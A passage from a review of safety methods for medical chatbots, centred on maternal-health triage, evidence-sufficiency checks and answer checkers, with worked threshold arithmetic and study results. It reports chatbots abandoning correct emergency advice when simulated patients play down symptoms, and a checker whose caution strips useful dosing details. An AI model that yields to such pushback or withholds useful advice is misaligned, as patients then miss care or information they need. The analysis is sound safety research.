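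The partners have since begun a small pilot. *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot* (Xu, Jha and Gottron) describes plans to assign users at random to the old scripted service or the new one and compare their engagement and reported health behaviour. That comparison may not reveal missed emergencies. *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India* (Rawat, 2026) describes a follow-up survey in the wider programme, but it will not reveal them either. The survey excludes women who lost a baby or had severe complications during childbirth, whose cases are the most likely to show that a warning came too late.

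### How many false alarms is a missed emergency worth?

Escalating more readily catches more emergencies but also sends more people to hospital who don't need to go. For the women using this service, an unnecessary trip can mean a long journey and a cost they can hardly afford. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary trip.

Let *p* be the probability that a message describes an emergency, *C*<sub>miss</sub> the harm of missing one and *C*<sub>false</sub> the harm of a false alarm. An ordinary answer has an expected harm of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>, and escalating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>. Escalating is therefore better when

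$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and if it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. The threshold should also vary by symptom, and should be very low for a possible sign of pre-eclampsia.

The formula assumes that escalation prevents the harm. If half the women can't reach a hospital in time, escalation prevents only half as much harm, and the threshold roughly doubles. The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although someone who has already had three may ignore the fourth.

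*C*<sub>miss</sub> and *C*<sub>false</sub> are value judgements that developers often leave unstated. *Two-Stage Triage System*, a practitioner's guide, recommends choosing thresholds from explicit costs. The 0.50 and 0.30 in Jha and colleagues' system are similarity scores, not probabilities, so they don't show what ratio of harms the team had in mind. To find out, someone would have to collect real messages that score around 0.30 and count how many are emergencies.

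A low threshold produces many false alarms when emergencies are rare. Suppose 2% of messages are emergencies and the benchmark's error rates apply. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.867}{0.02 \times 0.867 + 0.98 \times 0.15} \approx 0.11$$

Only about one alarm in ten would be real, compared with nine in ten on the benchmark, where 60% of the questions were emergencies. The system may still be worth having. Of 10,000 messages, it would miss 27 emergencies and raise 1,470 false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 27 × 50 + 1,470 = 2,820 false alarms. The equivalent figure is 10,000 for escalating nobody and 9,800 for escalating everybody.

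The 2% is an assumption, and the real share can be much higher or lower. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a service run by Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp. Its triage system flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages (18.7%) as emergencies, and nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as mistaken. If the remaining flags were correct, at least 15% of all messages were emergencies. Jha and colleagues' system raised the alarm on 0.5% of messages to a similar service in India.

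The populations differ, since many of Noora's users have recently left hospital and some have high-risk pregnancies. The two services may also define an emergency differently. A hospital that applied one service's threshold to the other could overload its staff or miss most of the emergencies it was trying to detect.

### Clinicians' rules and a model that reads

Noora's system, TRACE, uses a language model only to pick out symptoms and details such as the trimester from the message. The symptoms come from a list of 184 that clinicians compiled. A program then applies 231 rules written by the same clinicians. For example, reduced fetal movement is an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first, and burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency if there is also fever.

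Jagga and colleagues compared this with two simpler designs on 427 real messages. The counts below follow from their published rates.

| Design | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280 other messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Model decides, using the clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, program applies the rules (TRACE) | 119 | 73 |

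The first row was Noora's original system, which missed 64 emergencies. Of the three, it is the closest to generation-stage escalation in Jha and colleagues' assistant, where the prompt gives the model a short list of signs and leaves the judgement to it. Noora's messages and list were different, so its miss rate doesn't apply to that assistant. But the same model caught 40 more emergencies when given the full rules, so most of the misses had more to do with its instructions than with its ability to read the messages.

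TRACE caught 36 more emergencies than the original system and raised 29 more false alarms. On this test set, that is worthwhile even if a missed emergency is no worse than a false alarm. Letting the model apply the rules itself caught another four emergencies but raised 14 more false alarms, so it is better than TRACE, the design Noora chose, if a miss is at least 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. However, a difference of four emergencies could easily be due to chance, and TRACE lets clinicians see which rule fired and correct it. Clinicians have added 48 rules since June 2026.

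Even clinicians find it hard to label the messages correctly. Two of them, working independently with the same information, disagreed on 17% of the messages. The only evidence on missed emergencies in daily use is that nurses did not report more of them than before. Nurses answer the patients themselves, so they still read any message that TRACE fails to flag. Users of an automated assistant do not have this safeguard.

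### Two layers with the same blind spot

Adding a second layer sounds like a way to multiply the protection. If triage misses a fraction *m*₁ of emergencies, the share that gets past both layers is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

Suppose each of two layers misses 20% of emergencies when tested alone. If their failures are independent, both miss 4% of emergencies. If the second layer misses 80% of the emergencies that the first one missed, both miss 16%, and most of the expected protection is lost. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these situations. The layers in Jha and colleagues' design share several causes of failure.

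| Shared cause | Effect on triage | Effect on the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| The patient leaves out a symptom | No rule matches | Nothing in the question suggests danger |
| The system gets the stage wrong | It applies the wrong level of urgency | It receives the wrong stage, and passages retrieved for that stage |
| Translation weakens the description | Similarity falls below 0.30 | The reranker uses a translation too and may drop the warning |
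| The sign is on neither list | No match | It has to know the danger from a passage or from training |

In the last row, incomplete evidence can defeat generation-stage escalation. For example, a pregnant woman might ask what cream to use because her palms and soles itch badly at night, which can be a sign of a liver disorder that endangers the baby. Itching is not among the ten signs in the prompt or the published rule patterns, so triage may well let the message through. The search uses the same words and could return passages about dry skin in pregnancy. GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to answer only from those passages, would then recommend a moisturiser.

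The woman with the headache is better protected, because the prompt lists vision changes as a warning sign and lets the model act on them even when only her question mentions them. If the search returned only the self-care list, the model should still give the emergency label. The model always sees the signs listed in the prompt, whatever the search returns, but the list covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

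Noisy evidence can cause the opposite mistake, unnecessary escalation. The prompt also requires the model to escalate if danger signs appear in the retrieved passages, and the system's reranker tends to place passages containing them higher. If a woman asked out of curiosity what pre-eclampsia is, the system would retrieve a page full of danger signs, and a model that followed its instructions literally would send her to hospital.

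Jha and colleagues write that escalation "must remain reliable even when retrieved context is incomplete or noisy", and give this as a reason to test triage separately from retrieval. But triage runs before the search, so poor evidence can't affect it. Poor evidence can affect the answering model, which they did not test separately. A direct test would take emergencies that triage had missed, remove the passages containing the danger sign, and count how many the model still escalated.

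Even an independent second layer would need a lower false-alarm rate than the first to do more good than harm. In the example of 10,000 messages, 27 emergencies remain among the 8,357 messages that triage has passed. A second layer with the same error rates would catch about 23 of them and add 1,250 false alarms. If one missed emergency counts as much as 50 false alarms, catching 23 would justify only 1,150 false alarms, so the second layer would do slightly more harm than good. The need for a lower false-alarm rate is one reason to use a model that reads the whole message.

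### Models that judge urgency alone

Other studies show how well models recognise emergencies when no separate triage step comes first. The least encouraging is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms, collecting 960 replies in all.

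ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised people who had diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or whose breathing was failing to get assessed within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were about 12 times as high when family or friends minimised the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

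Chatbots did much better in a test of psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 cases and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low. The trade-off was false alarms, since 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, they chose the right level only about a fifth of the time.

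These conditions made the task easier, because the prompt defined the four levels and each message, typically 564 words long, contained every fact needed. The maternal-health assistants get a few words in mixed languages and have to answer a question at the same time. The chatbots reported high confidence for all 23 errors, so their confidence did not help identify them.

In both studies, the emergencies that the models missed tended to lack textbook signs. In the psychiatric test, chatbots often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly but advised care within 24 to 48 hours, rather than immediately, because the person had no suicidal intent or was not violent. ChatGPT Health likewise recognised textbook emergencies but missed less typical ones. Written rules also work best on textbook signs, so a rule layer and a model may both catch heavy bleeding but miss an unusual case. This is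 another reason to doubt that their failures are independent.

A model can also mention the danger without escalating. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who reported chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model agreed that anxiety was likely, listed warning signs such as fainting, and said to seek emergency care if any of them occurred. Clinicians judged this a triage mistake because someone with heart disease and chest tightness needed immediate guidance rather than a conditional warning. A system that reads only the label on the first line could send out such an answer as an ordinary "pass".

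### An escalation that doesn't last

Patients often reply to a warning, and the system's next answer can undo it. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya, with a language model playing the patients for up to ten turns. Local experts checked the simulated patients against real conversations. The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first, but they tended to back away from that assessment when the patient played it down without giving new medical information.

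One chatbot agreed with a simulated pregnant patient that her vaginal bleeding was "not a problem" because it had happened after sex. Another accepted that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks "can be normal" after the patient said that babies sleep a lot. The failure occurred with MedGemma, which has medical training, and with the general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The simulated patients had instructions to push back, so the study shows that this can happen in working services, but not how often. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the testing tool or for the organisations behind the chatbots.

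People may argue with an alarm because they are frightened or can't afford to lose a day's pay. Jha and colleagues' published procedure processes one message at a time and doesn't carry an earlier alarm forward. If the woman with the headache gets the emergency reply and answers, "It's probably just tired eyes, what can I take?", her second message contains no listed danger sign, so it could pass triage, retrieve the self-care list and get an ordinary answer.

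The same weakness affects someone who describes a headache in one message and blurred vision in the next. A system could reduce both problems by running triage on the whole conversation and keeping an alarm active until a clinician clears it or the patient supplies a new fact that changes the assessment, which a remark like "I'm tired" would not do.

### Retrieving evidence about urgency

Retrieval can improve triage when it searches for the right information. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested this on 236 visits to a hospital emergency department in Hong Kong. The model DeepSeek-V3 received the nurse's notes from each patient's arrival and assigned one of five urgency levels. In one version, it also received sections of the local triage guideline and similar cases from a collection of 3,000 earlier visits.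 Senior nurses who had not seen the original decisions set the correct levels.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level correct | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Rated too urgent | 68 patients (28.8%) | 30 patients (12.7%) |
| Not rated urgent enough | 4 patients (1.7%) | 3 patients (1.3%) |

The last two rows group the five levels into three bands. Retrieval more than halved the number of patients rated too urgent without increasing the number rated not urgent enough. The last row improved by only one patient, so the study provides good evidence about false alarms but little about missed emergencies. Among 130 patients whose condition later proved serious, the retrieval system recognised 124 and the nurses on duty recognised 117.

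This would be harder for a patient-facing chatbot, because a nurse had already seen these patients and recorded their vital signs. Wong and Wong's search was also easier, because it looked for guidance on how urgent a set of symptoms is, whereas Jha and colleagues' assistant looks for passages that match the user's question. When a woman asks what she can take for a headache, the assistant's search favours passages about paracetamol.

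A maternal-health assistant could run both. Before choosing its label, the answering model would receive the results of a separate search for urgent causes of the symptom at that stage of pregnancy, whatever the question was about. For the woman with itching palms, the model might then receive a passage on liver disorders alongside the one on dry skin. The separate search would give the second layer some information that doesn't depend on how she phrased her question, though it would still fail if the system had the wrong stage of pregnancy or the collection had no such passage.

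## Do checks on the evidence or the draft answer reduce harm?

Developers can also take some decisions away from the answering model. A separate program can assess the retrieved passages before the model answers, the system can quote guideline sentences verbatim, or a checker can review the draft answer before the user sees it. Researchers have tested all three, mostly by counting errors in answers. None of the studies described here followed patients to see whether fewer came to harm.

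### Do the passages contain enough?

A check on the evidence needs a definition of "enough" that works without knowing the right answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, provide one. A question *Q* with retrieved passages *C* has sufficient context if and only if

$$\exists A' : A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C$$

The passages must also resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passages add that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. But the plausible answer doesn't have to be true, so a passage with a wrong answer can count as sufficient.

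This definition works poorly in the case of the pregnant woman with the headache. "Take paracetamol" is a plausible answer to "What can I take?", so a literal rater would accept the self-care list. Joren and colleagues also call a context insufficient if it is incomplete or lacks specialised knowledge that the question requires. A rater could reject the list on those grounds, but only if it knew about pre-eclampsia, which is the same medical knowledge the answering model needs.

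To test automatic raters, the researchers labelled the contexts for 115 general-knowledge questions by hand as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, was right on 93% of them, and a smaller model called FLAMe was right on 88%. The published rates imply that 53 of the contexts were insufficient, and that Gemini accepted 4 of these and FLAMe accepted 10. In medicine, accepting an insufficient context is usually more dangerous than rejecting a sufficient one. FLAMe also reads long contexts in pieces and accepts the whole context if it rates any piece sufficient, so it could accept a context because of one piece that contains only the self-care list.

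Checks on the evidence or the draft answer are useful because models abstain less often when given retrieved text. In one comparison, adding passages reduced abstention from 100% to 19% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this drop is appropriate because many passages contained the answer, but when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Instructions don't reliably prevent this. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), 12 models explicitly instructed to abstain still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence.

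### Abstaining selectively

The simplest rule, abstaining whenever the rater labels the passages insufficient, would discard every correct answer the models give to such questions. In Joren and colleagues' study, models answered 35% to 62% of them correctly, partly from training and partly by guessing on yes/no questions.

Their selective-answering method therefore combines the rater's label with the model's confidence. Let *s* be 1 if the rater finds the context sufficient and 0 if not, and let *c* be the probability that the model gives to its own answer being correct. A simple statistical model, fitted to past questions, estimates the chance of a wrong answer:

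$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)}}$$

The system abstains if the estimate is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right, so a medical service could choose a lower threshold than a quiz app.

The method raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 27B on another dataset, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero, so the sufficiency rating added nothing. The questions were general, and the evaluation did not weight errors by how dangerous they were. A patient service would also have to decide what to tell people when it declined to answer their questions.

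A model's confidence is a poor warning of error because it measures how strongly the context and the model's training support an answer. When a clear self-care list supports paracetamol, a missing warning does not make the model less confident. In Wind and colleagues' radiology study, confidence averaged almost 88% even for high-risk errors. *BioHarness*, a system for biomedical questions, uses the probability of the first token in a draft answer to help decide whether to search further. Its developers treat that probability as a rough guide for routing questions, not as a calibrated estimate of correctness.

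### Checks that look for the missing part

A more promising approach is to compare the passages with each part of the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* presents a checker called RINSE that combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages, taken together, as sufficient. No single signal worked on every dataset. The check is fast enough to use, taking 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

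If the woman mentions her pregnancy and blurred vision, the first signal could reveal the gap without any medical knowledge, because the self-care list covers neither. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a related method for scientific claims and questions, including PubMedQA. The method splits each claim or question into conditions, checks each condition against the evidence, and abstains when support is too weak. Neither method would help if she mentioned only a headache.

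By contrast, *SURE-RAG* (2026) checks whether the passages support a draft answer, contradict it or are insufficient to justify it, and releases only supported answers. Like a faithfulness check, it would therefore release the self-care reply and probably block the correct advice to call the maternity unit.

A system that detects a gap in its evidence can search again. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a design for medical questions, uses a model to check whether the evidence is sufficient after each round of retrieval. If it isn't, the model identifies the missing conditions or reasoning steps and writes new searches for them. *MMCRAG-Resp*, a system for respiratory disease, scores each retrieved item. It accepts items scoring at least 0.72, supplements those between 0.40 and 0.72 with related material, and replaces anything lower through a new search. Scoring items individually can remove poor passages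 but can't detect when a set of good passages lacks a warning.

Checks can also look for missing facts about the patient. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) describes ClinDet-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an incomplete description of a patient contains enough information to apply a clinical criterion. According to *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), KnowGuard explores a network of medical facts over several turns of conversation to decide when to abstain.

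A yes/no check on whether the evidence is sufficient is also too crude for many questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that, like the pregnant woman's, are only partly covered by the evidence, so a system should answer some parts and abstain on others.

Sufficiency checks offer little protection against false evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) included one condition in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in a passage. That passage is still sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. An instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

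### Grading evidence by reliability

Another option is to keep uncertain evidence but limit its use. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, did this with Chinese diabetes guidelines. Language models first extracted short facts from the guidelines, such as "patients with high uric acid – use with caution – diuretics". Each fact *t* then received a score:

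$$Q(t) = 0.3 \times \text{structure} + 0.7 \times \text{support}$$

The structure score measures how well the fact fits the expected form, for instance whether a "treats" relation links a drug to a disease. The support score depends on how many of the models extracted the fact, how many passages contain it and whether a person has checked it.

Facts scoring at least 0.85 form the core tier, those from 0.70 to 0.85 form the extended tier, and the rest are exploratory. In a sample that experts checked, about 94% of core facts and 78% of extended facts were correct. The prompt instructs the answering model not to present exploratory facts as definite conclusions. For doses, contraindications and adverse reactions, the model may use exploratory facts only for reference and should prefer core ones. The reference-only rule doesn't apply to extended facts, although more than a fifth of those in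 the sample were wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on 301 questions with known required facts. Without retrieval, GLM-4-Plus omitted required knowledge in 16.3% of answers and, on a separate measure, contradicted the guidelines or extracted facts at a rate of also 16.3%. The full system reduced these rates to 5.3% and 2.7%, respectively.

Ordinary retrieval accounted for most of the reduction in omissions, lowering the rate to 8.3% before the system used any reliability scores. Ranking facts by reliability lowered it to 5.0%. Adding the tiers and their rules to the prompt then reduced conflicts from 4.7% to 2.7%, but this difference of about six answers could be due to chance. The restrictions on weak evidence are sensible, but this test doesn't establish that they make answers safer.

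The test may also have understated how often omissions occur in practice. The collection was designed to contain every required fact, and an answer counted as an omission only if the required knowledge was entirely missing. Even so, 15 of the 16 remaining omissions occurred because the search didn't return the fact. GLM-4-Plus helped extract the facts, wrote the answers and judged them, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own work. Two diabetes clinicians who didn't know which system had written each answer also preferred the full system, rating its answers 4.68 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for those written without retrieval.

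Reliability scores can also miss facts that have lost a condition, such as a disease stage or patient group, and so appear to apply to everyone. Experts found 57 such facts among the 859 incorrect ones they examined. These made up about 7% of the errors among facts with the best structure scores and 6% in the next group. A fact without its condition can still have the expected form, so the structure score is unlikely to detect the omission. Hu and colleagues' system also retrieves the original guideline passages, which may restore the condition.

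### Copying instead of rewriting

A system can avoid rewording errors by quoting the source instead of letting the model write the answer. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeLLM* with British hospital guidelines. A model chooses one guideline from a list, reads it with numbered lines, and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines. A program then prints those lines verbatim.

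The main test used 96 questions about acute care, with guidelines averaging 746 words. Ive and colleagues compared line selection with a "safety" prompt. Under the safety prompt, the model had to return the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and label each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the output, and precision is the share of the output's words that appeared in the reference answer. The lower rows show ratings by clinicians on the research team.

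| gpt-oss-120b | Line selection | "Safety" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Word recall | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Word precision | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Average length | 109 words | 45 words |
| Rated "just right" | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

When only medical terms were counted, line selection had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.56, so nearly half of the terms in its output were not in the reference answer. The clinicians found no major omissions in 96 answers, but with a sample of that size the true rate of major omissions could still be about 3%.

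The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The published line-selection prompt instructs the model to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when in doubt. The safety prompt instructs it to select the smallest set, so it produced shorter answers with more omissions, even though it has a label for safety-critical sentences. Developers who want answers to keep their qualifiers should be wary of asking for brevity.

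Recall may also have been high partly because clinicians had made the reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines. On 50 questions about longer cancer guidelines from Somerset, where clinicians wrote the answers in their own words, word recall fell to 0.57 and precision to 0.23. The different wording and longer documents could both have contributed.

Copying can't restore a sentence the system never retrieved. The model must choose exactly one guideline and is instructed to pick the closest if none fits perfectly. If it chose a general headache guideline for the pregnant woman, the answer could quote that guideline accurately and still lack the warning about pre-eclampsia. Copying can also leave out a condition in a neighbouring line or a table. One answer about when a patient with ureteric colic could safely go home omitted the criterion on the stone's size and position, which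 required a separate table.

Ive and colleagues also tried a method in which one model drafts an answer from memory and a second copies guideline sentences that support, correct or add to it. On longer guidelines, this method usually had higher recall than line selection. The draft may help the second model find relevant text, and any false statements in the draft don't reach the user. For the pregnant woman, a draft that mentioned pre-eclampsia could help the second model find the right sentences, but only if the system had already chosen a guideline that contained them.

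In *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, Sato, Matsushita and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to patients awaiting a tooth extraction or gastroscopy. Their system returns answers that clinicians wrote in advance and uses a language model only for small talk. It correctly classified 98.3% of test messages as clinical questions or casual conversation, but this figure doesn't measure whether it returned the right answer. A patient could still receive an answer written for a slightly different question.

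### Scoring the draft before release

If the model does write an answer, another model can check it. In *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026), a small model first sorts the patient's question by risk. It can ask about missing details such as pregnancy, and it passes safety instructions to GPT-4o-mini, which writes the draft. Llama-3.1-8B then scores the draft from 1 to 5 for clinical safety risk and for hallucination risk. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it tries up to three rewrites and blocks the answer if none passes.

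The researchers removed parts of the system in a test on 200 questions designed to provoke hallucinations.

| Version | Drafts passing both scores | Rewritten | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Without the safety score | 98.0% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| Without the hallucination score | 58.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Without the first model's sorting and instructions | 39.0% | 0% | 61.0% |

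The hallucination check cannot explain most of the rise in the pass rate from 58% to 99.5%. Without the check, 42% of answers had a hallucination score of 3 or more, but the full system rewrote or blocked only about 1% of its drafts. The drafts must therefore have differed between the two runs for some other reason. The last row has a similar problem, because that version rewrote nothing and so seems to have lost the rewriting step as well as the first model.

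The system's own scores also determine what counts as success, so a pass rate of 99.5% means that Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost nothing. No clinicians checked the answers. In a separate test, the hallucination score had an AUROC of 77%, so it would rank a hallucinated answer as riskier than a true one about 77% of the time. It was less sensitive to plausible falsehoods, which are also the hardest for patients to notice. The checker receives no retrieved evidence, so it can assess the draft only from its training.

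The release rule may favor less informative answers. In the paper's opening example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini on its own tells her to consult her healthcare provider and says that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, but that regular or high doses are typically not advised. The researchers rate this reply as high-risk because they consider it a prescription. The released answer says only that aspirin is "sometimes used in specific circumstances" and can pose risks, and refers her to a professional. This may prevent her from taking aspirin unsupervised, but it leaves out the useful details about dose and pre-eclampsia.

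Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too cautious. Their list of safety violations includes diagnosing, prescribing and endorsing harmful actions, but it does not include failure to mention an emergency. "Please consult your healthcare provider" might therefore pass as a reply to the woman with the severe headache, although it gives her no reason to call today.

### A checker that can look things up

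The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a checker that explicitly covers omissions. It takes a response, the patient's information and any available evidence, then labels the response "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gives a reason. A "Safe" label requires enough information to support it. The response must be labelled "Unsafe" if missing or conflicting information leaves a significant safety concern unresolved. The developers also trained the checker to locate risky text and, for an omission, to mark where the missing warning belongs.

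This approach suits the headache case well. A reply that recommended rest should fail because it doesn't address a possible emergency, even though every sentence in it is true. But "Unsafe" covers both a harmful answer and one that the checker can't confirm is safe. The system should rewrite a harmful answer but may need to ask the patient a question about an unconfirmed one, so it has to use the checker's explanation as well as the label.

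The checker can also search for evidence that the answering model didn't have. In one example, a response recommends a statin to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL and cites a guideline that excludes people with levels above 190. The drug may still be appropriate, but the guideline doesn't support giving it to this patient. A checker that confirmed only that the guideline recommends statins would miss this error.

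The model's 4, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions had average F1 scores of 82.3%, 82.4% and 87.4% on the developers' own benchmark. F1 is high only when a checker finds most unsafe responses and raises few false alarms. The benchmark's 11 parts also cover legal compliance and ethics, including privacy and research rules, so the average doesn't show how often the model detects an omitted warning.

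### Comparing a draft with past replies

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford (2025) studied a system that checks replies a language model drafts for clinicians to edit and send. For each draft, the system finds up to five similar past patient messages with the clinicians' replies, matching the clinician, department and specialty where possible. A second language model uses them to decide whether the draft contains an error and, if so, which of 59 types.

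A doctor reviewed 100 drafts to provide the reference labels. The table compares the checker with and without past messages.

| | Without past messages | With past messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found and correctly labelled | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Share of error labels that were right | 22.7% | 44.0% |
| F1 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| Drafts flagged (the doctor flagged 57) | 43 | 36 |

Including past messages nearly doubled F1, which is good evidence that a checker benefits from seeing more than the draft. But the last row shows that even if all 36 flags were correct, the better version missed at least 21 of the 57 drafts in which the doctor found an error. It identified the types of error more accurately but flagged fewer drafts. The reference depends on one doctor's judgement. The team also chose the sample to include many drafts that the checker had flagged, so the error rates don't apply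 to ordinary messages.

Past replies are useful for checking a draft against local practice, such as when a clinic wants a patient to book a visit, but they are less dependable for rare dangers. If clinicians had seldom answered a message about headache and blurred vision in pregnancy, the five closest examples might all be about ordinary headaches, and the checker might not flag a draft that recommends rest. In this system, a clinician still reads the draft before the patient does, but a patient-facing assistant with the same checker would send any errors it missed directly to the patient.

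How well one language model can judge another also varies greatly with the task. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models agreed poorly with radiologists about hallucinations, missing some and reporting others where there were none. GPT-o3 mini did better in *Artificial Authority*, where its ratings of patient-record summaries agreed strongly with clinicians' (0.82, with 1 being perfect). It used a validated list of nine qualities that clearly described what a good summary should contain.

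### Why an omission is harder to detect than a false claim

A checker can compare a false claim with a source because the claim appears in the answer. An omission leaves no text to compare, so the checker must first work out what the answer should have included, which depends on the patient.

Let *N* be the statements that a safe answer needs, *E* the statements in the retrieved passages and *A* the statements in the answer. A faithfulness check looks for statements in *A* that *E* doesn't support. The omissions are the statements in *N* that are missing from *A*, and they come from two places:

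$$N \setminus A = \underbrace{\big((N \cap E) \setminus A\big)}_{\text{retrieved but left out}} \;\cup\; \underbrace{\big(N \setminus (E \cup A)\big)}_{\text{never retrieved}}$$

If the retrieved passages included the pre-eclampsia warning and the model left it out, a checker given the same passages has a fair chance of detecting the omission. If the search missed the warning, the checker can detect the omission only if its training covered the warning or it runs its own search. A checker similar to the answering model may have the same gap in its training, and the same passages would not fill that gap.

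A model can leave out information even when it has the original data. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study of AI-written clinical notes in which this happened at a rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for hallucinations. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that leaving out a contraindication may do as much harm as inventing a fact.

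Automatic repair can cause an omission. If the answering model adds a warning about pre-eclampsia from its training, a system that deletes unsupported claims would remove a warning the woman needs. It would be safer to search for support before deleting a warning, and to keep the warning or refer the case to a clinician if the search finds none.

A checker could also run the separate search for urgent causes that might help an answering model escalate. If it searched before reading the draft, it could compare the draft with a list of dangers that the draft's reassuring tone had not influenced.

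## How safe have these assistants proved in evaluation and in use?

On average, language models do better on medical tasks with retrieval than without it. A 2025 meta-analysis of biomedical studies found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53), according to Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, an odds ratio of 1.35 would mean

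$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times 1.35 \approx 2.03, \qquad \frac{2.03}{1 + 2.03} \approx 0.67$$

or about 67% correct. That is a useful gain, but it still leaves one answer in three wrong.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies published up to April 2025, 18 of which covered retrieval. It reports that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50%, but it rates only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, and the outcomes varied too much to pool. Averages like these also can't show what happens when the search misses relevant evidence, so each study's set-up matters more than its overall result.

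### A near-perfect score on British guidelines

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built on 300 NICE guidelines, cut into 10,195 passages. Its search put the right passage in the top ten results for 99.1% of 7,901 test queries. A language model had written each query from the passage the search was supposed to find, which probably made the task easier than finding evidence for a patient's own question.

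Several models answered 70 questions drawn from the guidelines, with ten passages supplied for each question. Seven NHS clinicians rated the answers from two of the models.

| | O4-Mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, scored by a language model | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy, rated by clinicians | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Unsafe answers per clinician, out of 70 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1 and O4-Mini were almost equally faithful, but clinicians marked three times as many of O4-Mini's answers as unsafe. Most of the unsafe answers left out information, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, and hallucination was a less common problem. A team that monitored only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer GPT-4.1.

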